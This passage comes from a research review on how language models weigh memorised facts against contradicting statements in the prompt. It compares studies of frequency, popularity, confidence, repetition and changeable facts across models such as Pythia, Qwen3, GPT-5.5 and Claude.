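| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth | Fifth tenth | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 36.6% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 5.9% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 31.8% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
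| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that Qwen3 may have been trained on so much text that it learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough for frequency to stop mattering. Alibaba reportedly trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The second is that the word-frequency list may be a poor match for Qwen3's training text.

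Neither reading works well alone. Qwen3-Base-4B was reportedly trained on the same 36 trillion tokens and shows one of the steepest trends, so a large amount of text is not enough to remove the effect. The list also predicted the behaviour of the four smaller Qwen3 base models well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.72. A poor match would have weakened those correlations too, unless Alibaba trained the larger models on very different text. The first reading works better if model size also matters, because a small model may be unable to store rare facts firmly however much text it is trained on.

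The detailed results suggest another explanation for the lack of a trend in Qwen3-14B, which is that it almost never gave the memorised capital. The share stayed between 0.3% and 2.4% in all ten bins, so there was almost no variation for frequency to explain. Low rates may also partly explain the result for Qwen3-32B, which gave 9% to 16% memorised answers. A strong trend would probably have been visible at those rates, but a weak one could be hidden. Low rates don't explain the result for Qwen3-Base-14B, whose shares ranged from 21% to 32% and still showed no upward trend. For that model, it is still a reasonable guess that even rare countries are firmly stored.

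The researchers classed Ministral-3 Instruct 14B as flat, and its correlation was close to zero, but it gave the memorised capital less often for the rarest countries. It did so for 63% of prompts about those countries, compared with between 80% and 99% in every other bin. Most bins were too close to 100% to show a steady trend.

The replication also tested models larger than Pythia-2.8B, where the original test stopped, and found that they gave memorised answers less often than Pythia-2.8B did. Averaged over the ten bins, the share of memorised answers rose from 15% in Pythia-1B to 39% in Pythia-1.4B and 64% in Pythia-2.8B, then fell to 34% in Pythia-6.9B and was 44% in Pythia-12B. All these models learned from the same text, so how often the countries appear in it cannot explain the fall.

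### Wording and post-training

All these breakdowns by frequency use one wording, the false statement followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Fouilhé and colleagues tried four other wordings on 2,000 prompts per model, without changing the false statement. When they ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of memorised answers rose from 0% to 95% for Qwen3-14B and from 2% to 95% for Qwen3-32B. These models had memorised the capitals, and their near-total agreement with the context depended on the wording of the question.

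The difference between the best and worst wording was 7 to 16 points in GPT-2 models, but it reached 90 points in Pythia-12B and 81 in one of the Ministral-3 base models. The frequency effect can look very different depending on the wording. In Qwen3-14B, the plain ending "The capital of Poland is" gave 71% memorised answers, so an effect in either direction could show up. A breakdown by country for that wording would test frequency better than one for the wording that produced almost no memorised answers.

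After denials such as "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160M still assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one for 97% of prompts, compared with 96% after the original false statement. In Pythia-12B, denial reduced the share from 51% to 9%. A small model that names London may therefore be repeating a recent word rather than following the claim. Du and colleagues likewise found that denials were more persuasive than plain statements for some queries and less persuasive for others.

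Post-training, in which a developer turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. On the capitals test, it lowered that share by an average of 10 points in Qwen3 and 14 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions. On questions about who wrote a book, the share fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 in Ministral-3 Instruct 8B. In Qwen3-14B, post-training lowered the average share for capitals from about 28% to 1%, so the model gave almost no memorised answers on that test because of post-training, not because of the original training text.

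Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and limited answers to ten new tokens. This keeps the comparison with base models fair, but the assistants worked outside the format their developers had trained them on, and the reasoning models had no space to reason. The size and even the direction of these changes could differ in ordinary use.

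### Repeating a claim in the prompt

A claim can be repeated in the prompt as well as in training. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia models a false statement about a capital once, the models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 29% to 96% of prompts, depending on the model. With a second copy, the share was between 85% and 97% for every model size. Four and eight copies added little.

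One extra sentence removed most of the difference between models. It added no evidence, so the change doesn't reflect a better-supported claim. Repetition also had a more reliable effect than extra text on other subjects. When the researchers put true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question, the share of context answers generally fell as the inserted text grew longer.

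Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by placing an asserted answer after a question and repeating it up to 1,000 times. Some of the models' answers changed immediately, some changed only after many copies, and others never changed.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the effect of repetition must level off, because a model combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages. Suppose the question contributes a value *a* and each copy of the claim contributes a value *b*, all with weight 1. After *N* copies the average is (*a* + *N* × *b*) / (1 + *N*), which approaches *b* but never passes it. Real models have many layers, and the weights vary with distance, but the proof shows that the model's internal state still settles at a limit. If the original answer is more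 probable than the asserted one at that limit, further copies won't change the answer. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and rotary embedding, a method of encoding word positions that many current models use.

In both studies, repetition soon stops adding much. The Pythia figures are averages over many countries, and a share of 85% to 97% leaves 3% to 15% of prompts where the true capital stayed ahead, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to about whether repetition always succeeds. The capitals test also uses one simple relation, whereas Hu and colleagues used general question sets, where some of a model's answers may be much harder to change than others.

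Repetition can also affect judgements of truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Griffin and colleagues showed a language model some statements more than once. The model rated the repeated statements as more true, but not as more interesting or important. A similar pattern in people is known as the illusory truth effect. The experiment measured ratings, and a model could rate a statement as somewhat more true but still give a memorised answer that contradicts it.

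### Other counts, mostly of recall

Since the Pile's release, the Allen Institute for AI has published the text used to train its OLMo models, and several groups have used it since 2025. Most of their studies test recall or something close to it, with no contradictory text in the prompt.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted exact matches of names in OLMo 2's training text and compared frequent entities with entities that appeared exactly once. They report that rare facts were 84% separable by a simple classifier in the models' internal states, while the models' own answers reached only 54%. If so, a closed-book test can miss facts that a model has partly stored, and researchers who discard every question the model gets wrong may discard some real conflicts.

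Ye and colleagues also compared facts that were in the training text with later events. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions about facts in the training text and 44% of those about later events. Part of this gap arose because, to avoid leaks, they had removed every question about later events that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer in open form, which left the ones that models find hard.

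The relation between frequency and recall appears in more detail in Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references existed and had the right details. They did not have the models' training text, so they estimated the frequency of a topic from the number of works listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this curve:

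quality = σ(α × log₁₀ parameters + β × log₁₀ works on the topic + γ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The fitted curve explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, models with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher within most model families, and topics with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. A larger literature also offers more references to choose from, so the 0.08 difference may partly reflect an easier task.

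The S-shape matters for the replication on capitals because frequency makes a large difference in the middle of the curve and almost none near the top and bottom. If a memorised answer's resistance to conflicting context follows a similar curve, frequency should matter less as models become large enough to store rare facts well. That would fit the result for Qwen3-Base-14B, but Smith and colleagues tested only recall, so extending the curve to conflicts between memory and context is a guess.

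Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with entity counts in the OLMo training text. They also asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into rankings. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts. Among rare entities, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for page views. A model's ranking therefore seems to track the frequency of rare names somewhat better than page views do, though still poorly. The researchers also conclude that the models' rankings follow the counts more closely than they follow page views, but their figures don't establish this because they didn't correlate the rankings with page views.

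*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how simply OLMo models represent relations such as the one between a country and its currency. The number of times the two names appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with the simplicity of the representation, compared with 0.66 for the count of the first name alone and 0.59 for the second. This favours counting pairs over single names, at least for predicting how a model stores a relation.

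Even a count of paired names can include text that does not make the claim linking them. Du and colleagues came closest among these studies to counting claims, by counting pairs within a 50-word window, but their method would also count a sentence saying that Warsaw is not the capital of Poland. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) looked at whole statements, but used frequencies elicited from language models instead of counts. Statements with a higher elicited frequency were less likely to be classified as false. A model might base both its frequency estimate and its classification on how probable the statement seems, in which case the two would be correlated whatever the training text contained.

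## Popularity and confidence in chat models

Researchers who study chat models rarely have access to the training text, so they use Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested whether five chat models resist false statements more when the question is about a famous entity. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

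### One false statement in three prompts

The test used 450 PopQA questions, divided by page views into equal groups of obscure, middle and famous. For each question, Jeripity Venkata randomly picked a wrong answer of the same type and turned it into a one-line statement. For example, the statement about a little-known film by Gus Trikonis named David Nutter as the director. Each model answered the question without context, then received the false statement in three different prompts.

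The simplest prompt put the false statement directly before the question. The second began by quoting the model's earlier answer ("You said ..."). The third was a two-turn conversation in which the earlier answer appeared as the model's reply. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", followed by the false statement and the question again.

| Context-following rate | Alone, obscure | Alone, famous | Answer quoted, obscure | Answer quoted, famous | Own reply, obscure | Own reply, famous |
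|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 52.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the statement stood alone, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time in every group, which left almost no variation for popularity to explain. In the two-turn conversation, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 24 points less often for famous entities than for obscure ones, while Gemini hardly changed. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous entities, but the results show that this was its rate for obscure ones.)

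DeepSeek's low rates of following the statement make it seem more resistant than it was. In the conversations, it followed the statement 53% of the time, and another 25.5% of its answers matched neither the statement nor its memorised answer, compared with 6% or less for the other models. It therefore kept its memorised answer only about 21% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that popularity is the main influence only when the memorised answer is also active in the prompt, and that evidence quality matters more when a document appears alone. Llama doesn't fit this well, because its rates already differed by 23 points with the statement alone. The claim about evidence quality rests on earlier papers, since this experiment used only one style of statement. The paper also misdescribes some of that earlier work. It tries to explain a contradiction between Xie and colleagues and a paper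 it credits to Augenstein, but its reference for the second paper has the first paper's identifier.

### What a tenfold rise in page views does to the odds

For the two-turn conversations, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers. It predicts the odds of following the context, meaning the number of answers that follow it for each answer that keeps to memory, from the logarithm of page views. The coefficients ranged from −0.376 for GPT-5.5 to −0.503 for Gemini. If the logarithm is the natural one, a coefficient β converts into odds like this:

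change in odds for ten times the page views = e^(β × ln 10)

Claude's coefficient was −0.391, so a tenfold increase in an entity's page views multiplies Claude's odds of following a false statement about it by e^(−0.391 × 2.303), or about 0.41. If the odds were 9 to 1 (90%) for one entity, they would be about 3.7 to 1 (79%) for an entity with ten times the page views. The multiplier was 0.31 for Gemini and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the other models. Gemini's margin of error runs from 0.13 to 0.79, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included answers that matched neither source.

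The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, which matters because the pooled coefficient for all five models is −0.918, about twice the individual coefficients. The figures agree if the individual coefficients use natural logarithms and the pooled one uses base 10, since −0.918 / 2.303 is −0.40. The group rates also support natural logarithms for the individual coefficients. Claude's odds fell from about 20 to 1 for obscure entities to 2.5 to 1 for famous ones. If −0.391 were the effect of a tenfold rise in popularity, that drop would take more than five tenfold rises, but the whole sample spans only a little over four.

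### Known facts and absurd answers

Page views are the only predictor in the regressions for individual models. Without context, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. Accuracy on PopQA rises with page views, so the famous group probably contained more facts that the models knew. That difference could explain some of the apparent effect of popularity.

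Llama's results give a rough idea of how much of the popularity effect comes from whether the model knows the fact. In the prompt that quoted its earlier answer, Llama followed the false statement on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Suppose that only knowing the fact mattered, and that Llama knew a quarter of the obscure facts and three quarters of the famous ones. It would then follow 76% of the false statements about obscure entities and 63% of those about famous ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. The actual gap in that prompt was 29 points. With these invented but realistic shares, knowing the fact would explain less than half of the popularity effect. The rest would remain, perhaps because Llama's memory of famous facts is stronger. The same comparison is uninformative for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini because they followed nearly every false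 statement in that prompt.

Choosing false answers at random also produced some absurd statements. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. A model can detect such absurdities only if it knows something about the subject, so they probably increased resistance mostly for famous entities. Jeripity Venkata repeated the analysis without the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false statement even when it stood alone. The strength of the popularity effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.34 to 0.16 but remained statistically significant. This test is strict, because Llama had answered most of those 60 questions correctly without context, so excluding them also removed genuine resistance.

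Most of the questions are about directors, screenwriters and genres, so the results may not hold for geography or science. The facts are also mostly settled. Augenstein reports that, for a set of questions that includes changing and disputed facts, how changeable a fact is predicts persuasion better than popularity does.

### The effect of having answered already

Popularity made a much larger difference for Claude and GPT-5.5 when their answer appeared as their own reply than when the user quoted it. Jeripity Venkata argues that these models treat a previous reply as a commitment but a quoted answer as more supplied text. However, only the prompt with the model's own reply also contained the words "New source disagrees". This warning of a conflict might have made the models more cautious whether the earlier answer was quoted or their own. Llama behaved almost identically in both prompts.

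Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude, then told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Half of the prompts showed Gemma's first answer, and the other half had "xx" in its place. When the advice opposed the first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

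Since nothing else of substance differed, the visible answer must have caused the resistance. Simple copying doesn't explain it. In a separate test on even numbers, which Gemma could solve perfectly, the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma switched from the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and only 8.8% when it was right. The study also included Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the researchers report the same tendency to keep a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

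Giving an answer first makes models more resistant, which supports Jeripity Venkata's account of commitment. But the experiment did not record how famous the cities were, so it does not show that the effect of popularity depends on commitment.

### Instructions about which source to use

Jeripity Venkata also gave all five models 100 of the questions with explicit instructions about which source to use. With instructions to use only the document, the published rate of following it was 100% for every model. With instructions to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors, the rates fell to between 6% and 71%.

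These percentages leave out answers that matched neither source. The published breakdown by popularity includes them, which makes it possible to work out the full counts for the own-knowledge instruction:

| Model | Published following rate | Followed the statement | Kept the memorised answer | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 of 100 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 of 100 | 61 | 34 |
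| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 of 100 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 of 100 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 of 100 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini followed nearly all of the statements in the conversations but almost none under this instruction, so an instruction could override its default of following them. However, it gave the memorised answer less than half the time under the instruction, so telling a model to ignore a document does not guarantee that it will give the answer it would have given without one.

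The instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study. Popularity still mattered for the two models that often disobeyed the instruction. DeepSeek followed 26 of 34 statements about obscure entities and 13 of 33 about famous ones, and Llama followed 19 and 9. Jeripity Venkata reports the same pattern in Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the difference there is between four statements about obscure entities and one or none about famous ones, which could easily be chance.

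In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze found models much less likely to follow context. They used questions with two documented answers, and kept a question for a given model only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. If a model answered that boulders from an impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

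In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore everything in the prompt and answer from its own belief. It was accurate 89.2% of the time with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed 5 in 100 false statements. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but the test materials probably explain much of the contrast. Jeripity Venkata's false answers were random and sometimes absurd, and the prompt warned of errors. In *Task Matters*, the plausible alternative came from a real source, and the prompt invited models to list every correct option, so some of the lost accuracy may come from models that chose both answers.

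The instruction to use only the document was also less effective in *Task Matters*. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. When the task was only to copy the sentence that answered the question, conflict made little difference. Answering from a one-line statement that contains the answer is closer to this copying task, which may be why all of Jeripity Venkata's models could do it.

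More forceful wording did not reliably improve accuracy. On the own-knowledge task with plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 19% with a weak instruction, 15% with a neutral one and 23% with a strong one ("You MUST ..."). With implausible contradictions, it was 37%, 37% and 47%. Plausibility therefore affected its accuracy more than the strength of the wording did. Averaged over all tasks, OLMo2-7B did worse with the strong wording, at 31% compared with 45%.

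### Confidence in the memorised answer

Popularity might affect how much models resist context because models are more confident about popular entities. This explanation holds only if models resist context more when they are confident in their answers than when they are unsure.

Chat models generally follow a document less often when they are more confident in their memorised answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They recorded the probability that a model gave to its answer without a document, then showed it a document in which they had altered the correct answer to varying degrees. In all six subject areas, and for all three models whose probabilities were available, the rate of following the document fell as the probability of the memorised answer rose. The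 slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 would follow the document 18 percentage points less often than one that gives it 0.5.

*ClashEval* shows that a model's confidence can affect whether it follows a document even when it has not stated an answer beforehand. When told to use reasonable judgement, GPT-4 followed documents less often than when told to adhere to them strictly, and the rate at which it followed them fell more steeply as its confidence rose.

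Whether models followed a document also depended on the value it gave. GPT-4o had memorised 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across the data, models followed values less often the further they were from the truth. Testing confidence with a single, extreme false value would therefore show less context-following than testing with a mild one.

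Wu and colleagues also used these probabilities to choose between a model's closed-book answer and the one it gave with a document. They converted both probabilities to percentiles, because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, and used the closed-book answer whenever its percentile was higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also ignored correct documents more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

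Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden and the advice opposed that answer, its rate of switching dropped abruptly above a certain confidence. For advice with a stated accuracy of 70%, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.96. Even for advice that was no better than chance, the threshold was 0.77.

### Agreement across paraphrases

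Developers often do not reveal a model's probabilities, and a single high probability may depend on how the question is worded. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured memory strength from answers instead. They asked each question in seven different wordings without context, grouped the answers that agreed, and computed

memory strength = Σ (share of answers in group) × ln (share of answers in group)

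If all seven answers agree, the strength is 0, the maximum. If six agree and one differs, it is 6/7 × ln(6/7) + 1/7 × ln(1/7), or about −0.41. If all seven differ, it is about −1.95. The researchers sorted questions into four bands. The highest band began at −0.25, so it contained only questions on which all seven answers agreed.

Li and colleagues then showed six models a sentence that contradicted the memorised answer, and had them choose between that answer, the sentence's answer and "uncertain". Every model chose its memorised answer more often as memory strength rose, on both PopQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4 kept its memorised answer on 13.3% of PopQA questions and 50.0% of those from Natural Questions. All six models also had stronger memories for Natural Questions. Its subjects are generally better known, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models had encountered them more often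 in training.

This result would be expected if popularity acts through the strength of a memory, but the comparison is between two whole datasets, Natural Questions and PopQA, which also differ in their wording and the kinds of answers they require. The researchers did not check whether famous entities had stronger memories within either dataset.

The multiple-choice format also affected the results. The options put the memorised answer in the prompt beside the false one, as in Jeripity Venkata's conversations, which may be why GPT-4 resisted a single sentence so often. The order of the options could also have a large effect. On PopQA, Llama 2 7B kept its memorised answer 0.4% of the time when that option came first and 59.4% of the time when the false answer did. Memory strength still predicted resistance in both orders. Claude 3.5 chose the memorised answer on only 2.0% of the Natural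 Questions items but chose "uncertain" on 41.6%, especially when its memory was strong. A memorisation ratio would miss this form of resistance.

### Popularity and confidence measured together

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, measured popularity and confidence on the same questions. The study used 100 famous and 100 obscure PopQA items and eight model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After receiving a contradicting document, each model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

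Among the obscure items, page views did not predict whether a model followed the document (p = 0.27), but the model's confidence rating did (p < 0.001). Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of following the document by about 38%. Models that had known the fact beforehand also gave slightly higher ratings (r = 0.134, about 2% of the variation). Jeripity Venkata interprets this to mean that knowing a fact makes a model more confident, which in turn makes it less likely to follow the document.

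The order of the test makes that interpretation uncertain. The models gave their ratings after reading the document and reasoning about it, immediately before their final answer. If a model's reasoning already favoured the document's answer, the model might report low confidence for that reason, and the rating would then reflect the decision instead of causing it. The probabilities in *ClashEval* and the agreement scores of Li and colleagues don't have this problem, because the researchers recorded them before showing the models any conflicting text. The lack of a page-view effect is also weak evidence, because the obscure items all had few views, with little variation between them.

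The main analysis left out answers that matched neither source, which made up 22% to 51% of responses to obscure items in the conflict conversation. Including them did not change the pattern. For obscure items, the average rating was 2.98 when models followed the document, 3.70 when they gave some other answer and 4.42 when they resisted it.

Claude appeared to be an exception, because over all conditions its confidence ratings had almost no correlation with whether it followed the document. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that Claude confidently followed documents it had been told to ignore. That does not fit well with the earlier experiment, in which Claude followed only 5 of 100 false statements under the same kind of instruction. It also does not fit well with the strong correlation for obscure items (−0.587), which includes the condition where Claude was told to ignore the document.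 A simpler explanation is that the overall figure includes prompts in which models were told to use only the document. Nearly every answer to those prompts followed the document, and a high rating meant confidence in it.

A model's confidence can also reflect an entity's popularity rather than what the model knows about it. GPT-4o's confidence ratings correlated more strongly with page views (0.31) than with whether it had known the answer (0.21), while Claude's correlated about equally with both (about 0.38). *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found that average confidence in multiple-choice tests stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, even though accuracy was 45% when that option was obscure and 3% when it was highly popular. A model may therefore reject a correct document about a famous entity because the name is familiar, even if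 it never learned the fact.

Among the famous items in the follow-up study, popularity and confidence each predicted resistance independently, so measured confidence does not fully explain the link between popularity and resistance. Either popularity has some other effect, or a five-point rating is too coarse to capture how firmly a model holds an answer. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Gemini gave the top rating in 91% of its responses.

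## Facts that change over time: two datasets with opposite results

Poland's capital stays the same throughout a model's training text, but the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's club changes, because journalists wrote about him while he played for each of several clubs. Developers shuffle this text before training, so "Real Madrid" and "Juventus" appear in no particular order as endings to nearly the same sentence. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) found that models can store several such answers at once. The researchers gave four models of about 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". When they changed only the year, the models' answers changed too. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly for at least two different periods, so the study shows that models can store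 answers this way but not how often they do.

Memorising several competing answers could make a model more likely to follow the context, because no single memorised answer has a large lead. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to one memorised answer and 10% to the answer in a passage. The model switches to the passage's answer when the passage raises that answer's probability above 50%. If two memorised answers share the 90% equally and shrink at the same rate, the model switches at one third. A model may also have learned that answers to this kind of question vary, which would make it more likely to adopt a new one.

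Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, expected the opposite. They argued that a strong memorised answer is harder for a passage to override, and that several competing answers are harder still. The persuasion score's formula doesn't support this by itself. In the example above, raising the probability of the passage's answer from 10% to 80% gives a score of 1.36 nats whether the remaining probability belonged to one answer or two. For the prediction to hold, competition between memorised answers would have to change how the model uses the passage, which only an experiment can show. Few such experiments exist. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's memory, one of which is *DYNAMICQA*.

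### DynamicQA: edit counts as a measure of change

Marjanović and colleagues took their static and temporal questions from PopQA. They called a fact temporal if Wikidata recorded more than one edit to it (the maximum was 23). This gave 2,495 temporal questions, and they sampled 2,500 of the rest as static. Another 694 questions concern disputed facts. To find these, they searched Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects for words that editors had changed and then restored, and treated both versions as possible answers.

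Each static or temporal question came with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, the original and one that replaced the answer with a similar entity. The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter chat models: Llama 2 Chat, Mistral and Qwen2.

They also adapted the persuasion score, which had looked only at the first token of an answer. To compute their coherent persuasion score, they sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it. A second language model put answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "Kubrick" and "Stanley Kubrick" would count together. For each group, they averaged the model's token probabilities over the answers, and then compared every group from one set with every group from the other:

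coherent persuasion score = average KL divergence over all pairs of a group without the passage and a group with it

The grouping keeps rewording from counting as persuasion. However, each group has the same weight, so if nine of ten answers name Kubrick and one names Stephen King, the one answer affects the score as much as the other nine combined. Like the original persuasion score, this score doesn't show whether the model adopted the passage's answer.

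The researchers counted persuaded cases, in which the model gave the passage's answer only after seeing the passage, and stubborn cases, in which it repeated an earlier answer that the passage contradicted. Llama 2 Chat was persuaded in 78.4% of static cases, 61.0% of temporal ones and 63.8% of disputed ones. It was stubborn in 6.2% of static cases and 9.4% of each of the other two types. The other two models were also persuaded less often on temporal facts than on static ones, by 17 to 19 percentage points. The coherent persuasion scores differed much less. Llama 2 Chat's were 6.87 for static facts and 6.59 for temporal ones.

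Within the temporal group, Marjanović and colleagues correlated Llama 2 Chat's coherent persuasion scores with three properties of the question:

| Property | Correlation with the coherent persuasion score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits to the fact | −0.27 | 7% |
| Page views of the subject | 0.101 | 1% |
| Variety of the model's answers without a passage | 0.003 | 0% |

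Passages shifted the model less on facts with more edits. The correlation with page views was weak and opposite to the usual prediction, with passages about popular subjects shifting the model slightly more.

A regression on persuaded and stubborn cases ranks edits and popularity less clearly. The paper calls it logistic, but its intercepts equal the persuaded share of these cases, so the coefficients can be read as changes in that share. In Llama 2 Chat, an increase of one standard deviation in edits lowered the share by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the correct answer's page views and 3 for the subject's. In Qwen2, the decrease was 7 points for edits and 6 for the answer's page views. In Mistral, it was 5 for edits and 6 for the answer's page views. Edits were therefore clearly a stronger predictor than popularity in only one of the three models, although Augenstein, a co-author,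 later described the result as consistent across models.

There is also little evidence that the models had competing answers in memory for the temporal facts. If they had, their answers to those questions should have been more varied when they had no passage. Llama 2 Chat's answers were slightly less varied for temporal facts than for static ones, while the other two models' answers were slightly more varied. Before being given a passage, the models did assign its answer a lower probability when the fact was temporal. That could make the answer harder to adopt even without competing answers in memory.

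### MuLan: kinds of fact that change

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) classifies facts by their relation instead of by their edits. It covers 35 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,500 well-known subjects for each. Thirteen relations are mutable, such as a country's head of government or a player's team. Twelve are immutable with one answer, such as a person's place of birth. Ten are immutable with several answers, such as the countries that border Chile. This last group is a useful control, because a model might treat a changing fact differently only because it has seen many answers to the same question.

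The researchers first ran a closed-book test and kept only the facts that a model answered perfectly and with high confidence. They then replaced the answer with a random one from the same relation and put the resulting false statement into a prompt of the form "Imagine that [false statement]. Then, [the beginning of the same statement]". They counted an update as successful if the model's answer exactly matched the replacement.

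| Model | Immutable, one answer | Immutable, several answers | Mutable | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 71.8% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 177 |
| Alpaca | 73.4% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 406 |
| Llama 2 | 56.6% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 182 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 39.7% | 39.3% | 52.6% | 2,138 |
| Falcon | 44.9% | 38.2% | 61.0% | 136 |
| Falcon Instruct | 30.2% | 33.1% | 52.8% | 583 |

In four of the six models, mutable facts were easier to update than both kinds of immutable fact. The original LLaMA showed the reverse, but it had only about 60 facts in each group, so this could be chance. The gaps for Llama 2 and Falcon, taken individually, could also be chance. The evidence comes mainly from Llama 2 Chat and Falcon Instruct, which had larger samples and clear differences.

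Fierro and colleagues checked whether popularity could explain the result, using the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject as a stand-in for training frequency. Subjects of mutable facts had fewer articles on average (65) than subjects of single-answer immutable facts (87). Among the most widely covered subjects, mutable facts were still easier to update in most models, though the difference in Llama 2 Chat was small (42.6% versus 41.1%). Among less widely covered subjects there was no clear pattern.

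Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Chat models generally follow context more when they are less confident, and over the whole dataset, Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for single-answer immutable facts but only 0.28 for mutable ones. Keeping only high-confidence answers narrows this gap in confidence but may not remove it.

The models' internal states contained information about which relations change. Fierro and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these states to separate mutable facts from single-answer immutable ones, then tested it on relations it had not seen. It was right at least about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A model could therefore use this information to accept a new prime minister more readily than a new birthplace, but the experiment doesn't show that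 the models did so.

### Exchanging the methods

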